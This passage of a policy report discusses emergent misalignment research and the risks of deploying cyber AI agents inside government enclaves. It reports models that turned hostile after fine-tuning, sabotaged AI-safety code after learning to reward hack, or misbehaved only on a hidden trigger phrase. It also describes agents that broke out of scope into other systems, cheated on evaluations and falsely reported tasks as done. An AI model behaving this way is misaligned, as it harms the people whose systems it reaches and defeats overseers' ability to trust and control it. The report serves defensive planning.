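A company can also reduce safeguards by retraining a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successors. Retraining a model for one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves on other tasks. When a model trained to do one bad thing begins to do unrelated bad things, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers, some of which said that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the eight questions.

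Other teams have found the same effect with different models and training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and even a model with only half a billion weights showed the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They largely reversed it with further training on a few hundred good examples.

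Two comparisons by Betley and colleagues suggest that a model retrained to refuse less is not necessarily misaligned. In one, they trained a model on the same flawed code, but the user in each example asked for it for a security class. The model showed no broad misalignment. In the other, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It refused far fewer of them but rarely gave hostile answers to the unrelated questions. What a model learns seems to depend partly on whether the training examples show it deceiving the user or giving the user what they asked for.

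A cyber model that learns to write exploits for defenders who request them is closer to these two cases than to the model that hid flaws from its users. Emergent misalignment is therefore a weak argument against such models. But the comparisons used GPT-4o, a much older model, and small amounts of training data. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber provides more direct evidence. The model nearly always stayed within its scope, though the test covered only this one kind of misbehaviour.

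How a company rewards a cyber model in training may matter more than whether the company reduces its refusals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training. When it later worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. A company that trains a model on poorly scored security challenges could unintentionally cause the same problem.

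An agency that holds and retrains a model's weights takes on this risk itself, and should repeat the broad behavioural tests as well as the cyber tests before using the new version. Even the broad tests can miss problems. Betley and colleagues trained a model that gave hostile answers almost only when a particular phrase appeared in the question, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found little wrong with it.

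### Four risks inside an enclave

In its safety plans for Astra, OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions by the model. A government also needs to distinguish misuse by its own staff from misuse by thieves, because different safeguards stop each. It also needs to plan for accidental errors in the model's work.

Misuse by an authorised user is the risk that depends most on the agency. In an enclave, the company usually can't watch for suspicious requests, and there may be no classifier. The model's refusal training remains, but it gives little protection if the agency has a version retrained to refuse less, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. The main safeguards are then the agency's own security clearances, limits on which files each person can open, a second person's approval for each target, and logs that the user can't change. Someone has to read those logs while the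 work is going on if they are to help stop an attack.

Theft is harder in an enclave because a thief with a stolen password can't log in from the internet and would also need a way into the building or the isolated network. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April got in through a vendor's environment, according to SC Media, so contractors need the same checks as staff.

Stolen weights are worse than a stolen account because the agency has no way to recall a copy, whereas it can close an account. Any useful protection, such as encryption or limits on who can reach the machines, must therefore be in place before a theft. While testing Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protection of the weights and restricted its test environments' network access.

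The risk that the 2026 incidents illustrate best is that the model itself will act harmfully. A correctly implemented air gap would have prevented the attacks on outsiders, but it doesn't protect the other systems inside the enclave, which may be more sensitive than anything the agents reached on the internet. For example, an agent sent to test a logistics system might try to get in through the payroll system next to it.

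The safeguards that remain are a sandbox within the enclave, login details that work only on the permitted targets, an explicit statement of scope and a monitor that can stop the agent. The first two are the most dependable, because they still work when the model does not follow its instructions. After its July incident, AISI decided to build monitoring that can block actions during a test, and to require a reason for any internet access.

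Isolating a model does not prevent errors in results that people trust. The model may report a flaw that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or take a shortcut and report the job as finished. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In the September simulation, Astra labelled a string of characters fake on the grounds that it was one character too short, but the researchers counted the characters and found that the length was correct.

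People can catch false reports by repeating the test on a clean machine, as CERT Polska did. This works equally well in an enclave if enough cleared staff have time for it. A report of no flaws is harder to check, because there is nothing to reproduce. Planting known flaws in a copy of the code helps here too, and a second model may find flaws that the first one missed.

### How far the results apply to government networks

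The percentages from these tests don't transfer to government networks. The institute designed its scenarios to tempt the model, and the July figures come from a handful of connected runs with unusual settings. A government team that uses a model to read source code gives it no live target and little reason to attack anything, so the team should see far less of this behaviour.

The same causes apply to government red teams, which may also combine a strong model without classifiers, a hard task, an agent that works alone for hours and a manually configured network. The AI Security Institute is a government body with experienced staff, and it still failed to foresee what its agents would do. Some agents have already reached government systems. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare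 statistics portal and opened non-public files.

The institute's latest test shows how capable these models have become and how hard it is to isolate them properly. In December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

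The institute had again switched off the models' safeguards. It had also made another configuration mistake, which let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than the institute intended. This time the models had no internet access, so the mistake distorted the results but endangered no one outside.

Zero Energy is a better guide to a government network than the earlier simulations, but it is not an exact match. Its machines had automated protection, but the attack was easier because there was no security team to respond and the institute had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. However, real government networks contain old software, forgotten accounts and thousands of users who make mistakes, all of which would help an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the National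 Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

An agency can get more relevant figures by testing its own set-up. It could copy part of its network, add decoy systems that are clearly out of scope, and run the exact model, instructions and monitor it plans to use. If the agent touches a decoy in even a few runs out of a hundred, the agency should tighten the agent's access before using it on the real network. The agency should also include some tasks that have no permitted solution, because an agent is most likely to try illegitimate options when it has run out of legitimate ones.
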